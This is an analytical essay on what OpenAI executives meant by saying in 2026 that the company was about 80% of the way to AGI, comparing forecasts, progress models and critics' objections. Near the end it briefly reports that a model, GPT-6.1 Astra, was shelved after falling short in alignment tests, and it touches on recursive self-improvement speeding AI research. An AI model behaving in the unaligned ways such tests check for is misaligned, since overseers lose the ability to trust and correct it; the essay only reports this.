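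Automation also creates work. If the team in the 100-day example has to spend 12 days checking what the agents did, the project takes 40 days instead of 28, and the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.5. Safety work adds delays that faster coding can't shorten. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

People also find ways around a bottleneck. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers made up for about 85% of the decline by moving computing power to other models. Amdahl's law would treat the Astra work as a step that everyone has to wait for, but researchers switched to other work. These figures don't measure whether that work was as valuable.

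The automated share also changes, because better models can take over work that people still do. If those models help to build their successors, the share may rise faster and faster. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. The limit of 5 applies only while AI does 80% of the work, and AI companies are trying to shorten that period.

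### Is an intern 80% of a researcher?

OpenAI said that by late August it had met one of its two research goals. Counting goals puts it at 50%, but that figure isn't very informative, because nothing suggests that the two are equally difficult. Counting Epoch AI's six phases of research gives a number much closer to Chen's 80%. If an AI intern can contribute to every phase except deciding what to work on, it covers five of the six, or 83%.

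That may be roughly how it looked to Chen. His researchers were handing more of the coding, troubleshooting and monitoring to agents every month, while he and his colleagues still chose the direction. However, contributing to a phase of research is much less than taking it over, and the agents often needed somebody to step in on longer tasks. Deciding what to work on also matters more than its share of the hours suggests, since a perfectly executed experiment on a bad idea wastes everyone's time.

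AI has made some progress on research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in somebody else's project is probably easier than choosing the project, but the improvement suggests that research judgement isn't permanently limited to humans.

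The answer also depends on which version of the researcher is the goal. OpenAI hasn't published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%, so the following estimates assume that its models led the same share of its research in August. If the "significant fraction" in the June plan means a third, OpenAI was 78% of the way there, and if it means half, 52%. If the goal is a system that leads all the research, the figure is 26%, and if only fully autonomous work counts, it is zero. A generous reader could take "in tandem" to include all work on which AI collaborates. At Anthropic that was already more than 90% of the work, so on this reading a company in the same position had met the 2028 goal before Chen gave his estimate.

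The 80% estimate is therefore compatible with the intern being done and the researcher arriving in 2028, but mainly if "researcher" means the modest version in the June plan. The fully autonomous researcher described in October 2025 was probably much further away.

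## How Chen's figure compares with what Brockman and Altman said

Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive, had given almost the same figure as Chen twice in the spring, once in an interview and once in court. By September he was saying that OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman gave no percentage, but he changed his position more often than Chen or Brockman.

### Brockman from April to September

Brockman gave the April figure after Kantrowitz asked whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI was already here. Brockman replied that people define the term differently. He called current models "very jagged", superhuman at writing code but still bad at some very basic things people can do, and said that deciding where to draw the line was more a vibe than science. When Kantrowitz concluded that OpenAI wasn't there yet, Brockman answered, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80%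 there."

Brockman then said that AGI would still be jagged but would have a floor, meaning that the AI could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. He expected that within the next couple of years. His endpoint is easier to reach than the charter's in some ways, because it leaves out physical work and doesn't require the system to outperform anyone. But it covers "almost any" task, which is much more than the charter's "most" work.

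Brockman gave the second figure while testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, accused it of breaching a charitable trust. Lopatto and Lawler, who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that Brockman made the remark on his first day of testimony, when OpenAI's own lawyers were questioning him. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) gives Tuesday 5 May as his second day, so the first was almost certainly Monday 4 May. Lopatto paraphrases the 80% figure but quotes Brockman's explanation that the models were "smart and capable but they're not fully connected to the world". He also said society was still working out how to integrate them.

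In April Brockman had talked about abilities the models lacked, but in May he described capable models that lacked the connections they needed to use their abilities. If the last 20% consists of those connections, much of the remaining work isn't AI research, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

Astra seems to have supplied much of what Brockman thought was missing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published on 4 September but conducted before the launch, he said that for two years engineers had needed to write a separate connector between the AI and each piece of software, and the AI couldn't use programs that lacked a suitable interface. An AI that can use a screen, keyboard and mouse can work with anything a person can, so it is "almost this universal connector". Brockman said that computer use had now crossed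 the threshold for him, although companies would still need guardrails and ways to oversee it.

His move from 80% in May to AGI in September therefore makes sense on his own terms. It is less clear that Astra meets the standard he set in April. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which seems too low for a system that can do almost any task on a computer, unless people would lose many of the same marks.

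Brockman is also unworried about memory, an area where GPT-5 lost ten points on the AGI Score. When the Stratechery interviewer asked whether AGI would need a model that keeps learning after training, Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He judges a system by whether, as a whole, it behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt, and he thought that letting models write notes had worked "unreasonably far". A model with good notes might meet his standard for memory and still get few points for long-term memory from Hendrycks and colleagues.

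In August, according to Heath's TIME report, Brockman suggested that people might later see this period as the moment when AGI was created. At the launch on 3 September, he applied the idea to Astra, saying "I think it might be about this model," according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* Brockman's view that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

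*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying "I think we're there", although he left readers to decide for themselves. He stopped short of a formal declaration by the company. When asked about one, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler). Twelve days after the launch, *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (Sina, 2026) reported that he had told the venture capital firm a16z that humanity had entered the AGI era.

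### Altman's claims and retractions

Altman had been lowering expectations of AGI since at least December 2024, when he guessed at the New York Times DealBook Summit that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". OpenAI had earlier written that AGI could "elevate humanity". Heath, who reported the remark for The Verge, also read it as an attempt to lower expectations. The change brought AGI closer too, since a system that changes less is easier to build.

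In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took it back, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, and said he had meant it as a "spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably no big one. This is the closest that he, Brockman or Chen came in 2026 to describing the remaining distance, but Altman didn't name or count the breakthroughs.

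By August, Altman was forecasting in the TIME report that OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year. Shortly afterwards, on the Sources podcast, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* dates the remark to a few days before the launch. Altman also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talk much more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence.

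The forecast and the dismissal don't contradict each other, because Altman could well expect a system that fits the word and also think the word useless. But the forecast is then less informative than it seemed, because it was about what OpenAI would call a system, and its chief executive doesn't think the name matters.

### A fraction, a threshold and a judgement in hindsight

Some of these statements estimate what fraction of the distance to a goal OpenAI has covered. Others are about whether the company has crossed a threshold, or will by some date. In his August remark, Brockman predicted when people will say, in hindsight, that AGI arrived.

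| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Altman | AGI will come sooner than most people think and matter less | Threshold, forecast |
| Early 2026 | Altman | OpenAI has "basically" built AGI; days later, only "spiritually" | Threshold, retracted |
| April 2026 | Brockman | 70–80% there | Fraction |
| 4 May 2026 | Brockman | 80% of the way | Fraction |
| 26 August 2026 | Chen | About 80% | Fraction |
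| 26 August 2026 | Altman | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI by the end of the year | Threshold, forecast |
| 26 August 2026 | Brockman | People may later see this period as the moment AGI was created | Hindsight |
| Days before 3 September 2026 | Altman | AGI is "sort of" here, or close | Threshold, hedged |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | "I think we're there" | Threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | Astra may turn out to be the model that marked AGI's arrival | Hindsight |
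| 15 September 2026 | Brockman | Humanity has entered the AGI era | Threshold |

Chen's 80% and Brockman's "I think we're there" can't both be true of the same system under the same definition of AGI. They made the statements only eight days apart, and Astra existed throughout. Chen may have been rating something weaker than Astra, such as the products on sale in August, or the two men may simply have disagreed. It seems at least as likely that they defined AGI differently, since Brockman said in both April and September that he was speaking for himself, and a research chief may well expect an AGI to do more than use a computer.

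Chen's figure fits Altman's forecast more easily than Brockman's threshold claim does, because a company can be 80% of the way to AGI in August and expect to reach it by December. If Astra was AGI, OpenAI already had such a system internally when Altman predicted one, and the company only had to start calling it AGI. Brockman did so in September, but he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

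Brockman's claim about hindsight is compatible with almost anything, including Chen's figure. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the first smartphone marked the start of the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. Astra could likewise mark the start of an AGI era while falling 20% short of AGI. Brockman would be wrong if progress stalled, or if a later model improved so much that everyone dated AGI from that model instead. Nobody will be able to check this for a couple of years.

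Because AGI has no fixed threshold, people can also announce its arrival more than once. Huang said in the spring that AGI was here, which is why Kantrowitz asked Brockman about it. In September, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, according to Information Age.

### Why the figure was still 80% in August

Brockman said 70–80% in April and 80% in May, and Chen said 80% in August. One would expect the percentage to have risen over those months, because OpenAI's models improved a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the company's score rose from under 1% in May to more than 60% with Astra, even in the harness that gives less help.

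Brockman's own estimates rose from 70–80% to 80% and then to "there". Progress seems to stall only when Chen's estimate is placed after Brockman's in a single series. Chen may never have shared Brockman's scale, and he might have said 60% if asked in April.

Rounding could also hide some progress. Someone rounding to the nearest ten would say "80%" for anything from 75% to just under 85%. OpenAI could therefore have gone from 25 points short of AGI to just over 15, almost two fifths of the remaining distance, without the figure changing. This can easily happen on a logarithmic scale like the earlier one for task length, where doubling the time horizon adds only 7.5 points.

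Or the endpoint moved. Suppose OpenAI's best model in May stood at 80 on a scale where AGI was 100. By August its successor stood at 96, but working with it had shown the researchers that AGI would really need 120. Then

96 / 120 = 80%

and the figure stays the same after a large improvement. Brockman's own standard has shifted like this over a longer period. He told Kantrowitz that if someone had shown him the systems of 2026 five years earlier, he would have said that they were what OpenAI meant by AGI. However, endpoints at OpenAI have moved in the other direction too, as Altman's did when he said AGI would matter less, and that would push the percentage up.

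Based on what Brockman said in court, the missing 20% may have been mostly a matter of connecting AI to the world. Better models would then do little to close that gap, and the estimate could still be 80% in August, as it was in May. This explanation is more plausible for Brockman than for Chen, whose job is research, and less plausible for August than for May, because Astra was so good at operating software.

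Chen may also have been repeating a number that was in common use at OpenAI, since Brockman had used it in public twice. More than one of these explanations could be true, and neither man has said anything that settles the question. So it would be a mistake to treat the three figures as measurements showing that OpenAI made no progress for four months, or as independent estimates that confirm each other.

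### The Microsoft agreement

For years, OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's board alone decided when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early, or at least to let Microsoft worry that it might.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, so a declaration could still save OpenAI a lot of money.

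In April 2026 they revised the agreement again, and OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, no matter how far its technology advances. Brockman was referring to this change when he said at the launch that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

The agreement might help explain Brockman's change of tone. While AGI was a legal term, OpenAI's president had to be careful about announcing it on a podcast, and "70-80% there" was a safe answer. By September he could call Astra AGI without starting a dispute over revenue. But Astra was new in September, so the timing fits a sincere change of mind just as well.

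The agreement can't explain why Chen stopped at 80%, because by late August neither a higher nor a lower estimate would have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### An insider's judgement or a sales pitch?

A planned share sale gives OpenAI's executives a newer reason to talk about AGI. Information Age puts the company's value at more than $852 billion, and Lopatto and Lawler's coverage of the trial puts Brockman's fortune at about $30 billion. If nearly all of that fortune is OpenAI stock, every 1% rise in the company's value makes him about $300 million richer. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, agreed with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term. But he told Information Age that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve it to keep raising money. Siegler also treats the launch announcement as marketing.

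The 80% figure is convenient for OpenAI. Investors could take it to mean that AGI is close enough to be worth investing in, but far enough away that OpenAI still needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. The figure also carries little legal risk, because investors can sue over a false statement of fact but would struggle to prove that an unexplained percentage was wrong.

The differences between the executives' statements are evidence against a coordinated sales pitch. Within about a week, Chen said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, Brockman said it had got there, and Altman said the word "AGI" was meaningless. A company that had agreed on a message would presumably have agreed on a number. Brockman also gave a range in April, admitted that the cut-off was mostly a vibe, and volunteered that the models failed at basic tasks. He then gave much the same figure to a jury under oath.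 The oath adds little, since nobody can prove that an opinion about a percentage is a lie, but his testimony was consistent with what he had told a podcast audience.

Brockman's forecasts give some support to the view that OpenAI's insiders know something outsiders don't. In April he said OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models that year, and Astra was much better. He also described an AI that would do research under supervision, like a junior colleague. OpenAI was due to have one by the autumn and, by its own account, had one by the end of September.

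Brockman also told Stratechery about a prediction he got badly wrong. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its staff seemed to see only flaws in the older GPT-3.5 by comparison. The company was paying about 200 people to test the chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Brockman couldn't imagine that anyone would want it, but it became an enormous success. OpenAI's staff understood the model better than anyone and still misjudged its value to other people. The charter defines AGI in terms of economic value, so a similar error could make Chen's 80% too high or too low.

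Chen probably meant what he said, though it also suited his employer. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join OpenAI, stay there and rise to the top, so its executives would probably give high estimates even if none of them owned shares. His sincerity is therefore only weak evidence that the figure is right. The best check on it is the disagreement inside the company. Two people who knew Astra well gave figures at least 20 points apart, so either figure could be off by about that much.

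### The critics

Most of the published criticism concerns Brockman, whose claims were more prominent than Chen's. Lopatto responded to the 80% figure Brockman gave in court with "lol and also lmao". In April, a headline in Ground News' *GPT Reasoning Models Have "Line of Sight" to AGI* contrasted Brockman's estimate of 70–80% with the opinion of a cognitive scientist who thought AGI was nowhere close.

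Walsh gave Information Age a more specific objection. He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and he was confident that someone could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman had celebrated as solved, tests only part of intelligence.

Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but Brockman had already conceded the point in April, when he predicted that AGI would still be jagged. They disagree about whether a system with such gaps in its abilities can be AGI. Walsh's standard requires it to match people at everything. Brockman's requires a minimum level of ability at computer tasks, so failing to tie a shoelace wouldn't count against Astra, but failing to fill in a simple web form would. The charter's standard covers only most economically valuable work, so a system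 could meet it despite both kinds of failure, if there were few enough of them.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She told Information Age that the charter's phrase "economically valuable" contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She said the phrase also leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. She finds OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", just as hard to define. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against.

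Her argument is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. Without a stable definition, nobody can show whether Astra is AGI. The argument damages Chen's figure more than Brockman's claim. People can sometimes recognise that something has passed a vague boundary, as everyone agrees that a two-metre man is tall, but saying that someone is 80% of the way to being tall requires an exact threshold for tallness.

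Bauschard's view is much closer to Chen's than to Brockman's. He takes a position between Brockman and his critics, calling Astra "proto-AGI". He accepts that it made major advances in computer use, rapid learning and persistent reasoning, but he sees no public evidence that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work or has human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

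Neither Brockman nor Altman appears to have answered these critics directly. Brockman's usual reply is that everyone has their own definition of AGI and can judge for themselves. That is a fair defence of a personal opinion about Astra, but it doesn't explain what the remaining 20% in Chen's estimate consists of.

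## What 80% implies about the date

Getting a date from an 80% estimate requires a rate of progress, which Chen didn't give. Under ordinary assumptions about that rate, AGI could arrive at any time from December 2026 on, or never.

### Three possible paths

The simplest assumption is a constant pace. If OpenAI was at 0% at its founding in December 2015, it covered 80 points in the 128 months to August 2026, or 0.625 points a month. The last 20 points would then take

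20 / 0.625 = 32 months

and OpenAI would reach AGI in April 2029. To finish by the end of 2026, it would have to cover them in about four months, eight times as fast as its average so far.

At a constant pace, the last 20% takes a quarter as long as the first 80%, so a later start date gives an earlier finish. Counting from the first GPT model in June 2018 gives September 2028. Rounding matters about as much. If "about 80%" meant 75%, counting from 2015 gives March 2030, and if it meant 85%, July 2028.

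Progress might instead double every year. OpenAI would then have been at 5% in August 2022, shortly before it released ChatGPT, and at 40% in August 2025. Going from 80% to 100% takes only a third of a doubling:

12 × log₂(100/80) = 3.9 months

That is just before Christmas 2026, so Chen's estimate and Altman's year-end forecast fit together almost perfectly on this path.

The gap could also halve at regular intervals. It went from 100 points to 20 in 128 months, which is 2.3 halvings, or one every 55 months. At that rate, the gap would be 10 points in March 2031, 5 points in late 2035 and 1 point in 2046, and it would never close. OpenAI could still reach AGI, because if 100% stands for a system with no weaknesses, one at 95% might already satisfy the charter.

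| Path | May 2026 | Early December 2026 | Reaches 90% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace since 2015 | 78% | 82% | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| Progress doubles every year | 64% | 97% | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| Gap halves every 55 months | 79% | 81% | March 2031 | Never |

Brockman's 80% in May fits the two slower paths better, but only if he and Chen were using the same scale.

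Even when the rate of progress is known, the implied date also depends on whether the 80% is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In April 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how fast METR's time horizon was growing (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Eli Lifland every 4.5. Suppose AGI requires a horizon of 10,000 minutes, as in the earlier example. At Kokotajlo's rate, a model at 80% on the linear scale, with a horizon of about 8,000 minutes, would reach it in under six weeks. A model at 80% on the logarithmic scale, with a horizon of 26 hours, would need almost 11 months at the same rate.

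### Hanson's survey

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson collected estimates from 2012 to 2017 that were much like Chen's. Hanson, who had been an AI researcher in the 1980s and early 1990s, asked people with about 20 years' experience how far their subfield had come in that time, compared with the distance to human-level ability. These estimates had a start, an endpoint and a duration, so they were much better specified than Chen's.

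Hanson himself guessed 5–10% for the parts of AI that use probability. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%. Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human ability 20 years earlier.

A subfield that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years at the same pace. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "at current rates of progress". According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the median answer implied that human-level AI would arrive 372 years after 2020.

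That was a small, informal survey of about 15 people, most of them from different subfields. A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same question and got 107 usable answers, with an implied median of only 36 years. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while those from researchers with at least 20 years implied 142, though only eight people were in the second group. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case people with long careers were averaging in the slow early years. Newcomers may also have overrated the progress they had seen.

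Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that researchers who were asked directly for a date expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, whereas the fractions implied centuries. One of her explanations was that Hanson had happened to ask people who worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress.

Assuming a constant pace was probably a bigger mistake than the choice of people. In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in 20 years, which at a constant pace puts human-level language in 2093. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the AGI Score in 2025. Cardie's standard for human-level language may have been stricter than the AGI Score's, but that can hardly explain an error of 68 years. Her 20% may well have been right. If that percentage had doubled roughly every five years, it would have reached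 100% around 2025.

### When the last part takes longest

Engineers know the opposite mistake well. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and take about twice as long as planned. One of its examples, a chip project it calls Rattlesnake, had a 34-week schedule. At the deadline the project seemed to be 79% complete, close to Chen's figure. At a constant pace, the rest would have taken nine weeks. But tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, tests of the second revealed more, and the team finished in week 81, 47 weeks late.

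The delay came mostly from work that the team had already counted as done. Quality checks miss some errors, and other teams build on the faulty work. When a later test exposes an error, the teams have to agree on a solution, redo the original task and often redo the work that depended on it. Ford and Sterman simulated this process and found that starting later phases before earlier ones are finished makes the syndrome worse, even when a project has plenty of people and money. Under schedule pressure, engineers also check their work less carefully. *The Liar's Club* (2003), the companion paper, adds that people sometimes hide known problems from managers and colleagues, which can make the delay worse.

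*Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to two causes that reinforce each other. Managers underestimate the size of the job, and they can't see clearly how much of it is done. If a team expects 100 tasks and has finished 90, it reports 90%. If the job turns out to have 150 tasks, the team had finished only 60%.

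Chen could easily be making the same mistake, since nobody has a complete list of what AGI requires. If the last part of OpenAI's work were as slow relative to the rest as Rattlesnake's was, OpenAI would finish in about 2041. I would not put much weight on that date. A chip has to work as a whole before anyone can sell it, but an AI model is useful long before it is AGI, and its users find many of its faults early.

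Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, made a related argument about reliability in October 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine. Each further nine, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes as much work as the first.

The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, so a success rate of 80% is worth 0.7 nines. If a job requires 99.9% reliability, or three nines, a system that succeeds 80% of the time is

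0.7 / 3 = 23%

of the way there, measured by effort. Chen's 80% isn't necessarily a success rate, but if it were, most of the work would still be ahead.

If effort stays constant, under Karpathy's rule the gap halves at regular intervals, as it does on the slowest of the three paths. That path halves the gap every 55 months, so each nine takes 15 years. Tesla's progress was much faster, even though self-driving is famous for its slow last stretch. Karpathy estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a gap of 20 points would shrink to 1 point between October 2028 and November 2029.

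Patel offered several reasons why AI might not repeat the history of self-driving. Mistakes on the road can kill people, so cars need more nines of reliability than most software does. But Karpathy had already said that a bug in important software can expose millions of people's personal data, and Patel acknowledged that AI writes code so fast that even rare errors would come up often. Patel also argued that self-driving engineers spent years on basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from language models with almost no extra work. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models provided, because they still had gaps and made many mistakes.

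He also warned against judging by demonstrations. Waymo gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, and 11 years later he still thought self-driving was far from finished. He pointed out that remote operators help the cars, so in some sense the companies had only moved the human driver out of sight. That is a good reason to be careful with claims that an AI system is "highly autonomous".

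The charter, though, only requires a system to outperform people, who make mistakes too, and many jobs need only one or two nines of reliability. Karpathy was also speaking before coding agents improved so much at the end of 2025. He said that Claude Code and Codex still felt to him like elementary-school students, but that description was out of date within months. At least in programming, reliability has probably improved faster than it did in cars.

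### When AI speeds up its own development

None of the examples from chips, older software or cars involved a product that could help build its successor. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is the best evidence that this ability now matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI.) Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

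If OpenAI has sped up by the same amount, it would finish the last 20 points in December 2027 at twice its average pace, 16 months after Chen's estimate, or in July 2027 at three times. If its pace is now double the average and keeps doubling every year, it would reach AGI in August 2027. None of these dates is early enough for Altman's forecast. But they may all be too late, because they are based on OpenAI's average pace since 2015, and OpenAI was probably already moving faster than that in 2024.

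METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in several ways, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, says in its full title that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An insider's percentage may therefore become both more valuable and harder to check.

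Errors in recent forecasts of AI progress also give some reason to expect AGI earlier than a cautious person would guess. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

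The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months. If Altman's four-month forecast is off by the same factor, OpenAI will have its internal AGI between the end of 2026 and September 2027. However, Todd's rule comes from forecasts of measurable progress, and OpenAI can decide for itself when to call a system "AGI".

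### Current forecasts

Published forecasts give very different dates, largely because they are about different systems.

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, as of November 2026 |
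| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, as of November 2026 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | A single system meets several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | September 2032, as of March 2026 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of the year. On 16 August, ten days before the TIME report, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They had also looked for alternatives to METR's time horizon, because they couldn't tell what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred replacement is based on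 how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they estimate how long the extra speed takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. This method also needs an endpoint, because the forecasters still have to decide what speedup counts as full automation.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, ahead of OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped write.

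They used several methods to turn this into a date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much research is led by AI gave late 2027. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, and later dates when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

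The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other single factor. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November at under 4%. A surprise that large could mean that AI is advancing faster than they thought, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down much.

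Both of their later milestones differ from the charter's AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one occupation. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts at virtually everything, so a system could outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", as the charter requires, well before then, unless it still couldn't do enough of the physical work.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of future events. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on it. In October 2025 their combined estimate was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy of the page on the Longterm Wiki, so the estimate became nine months earlier in about five months. That copy predates both Astra and METR's report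 on Anthropic, and forecasters who have seen both would probably choose an earlier date.

The Metaculus definition, which Manifold's betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised* also uses, makes a late date more likely too. It requires a system to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange messages, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine. One strange weakness could be enough to fail, but a system could have many and still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. So OpenAI could have AGI under its charter years before Metaculus's forecasters would count it.

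### From September to early December 2026

OpenAI kept making progress after Chen gave his estimate. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. When Altman announced the research intern on 29 September, he said the company had reached that goal "a few weeks ago". According to Constantin, Patwardhan added that OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades.

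That same week, though, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Constantin reports that Altman said the model did a little worse on a few of the company's evaluations and called the decision an "abundance of caution". Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. As with Rattlesnake, but on a smaller scale, late tests found a problem in work that had seemed nearly finished. But OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model.

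Shelving a model doesn't count directly against Altman's forecast, because an internal AGI needn't be safe enough to sell. But shelving models could still slow OpenAI down. Altman told CNBC that alignment, safety, monitoring and security "have to stay way ahead of capabilities". A company that follows that rule will sometimes have to stop and wait for its safety work.

By 5 December OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an internal system that it calls AGI, and Altman's deadline was still 26 days away. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence about the pace, because OpenAI would still have been short of AGI in either case, at 97% if progress doubles every year and at 82% if the pace is constant.
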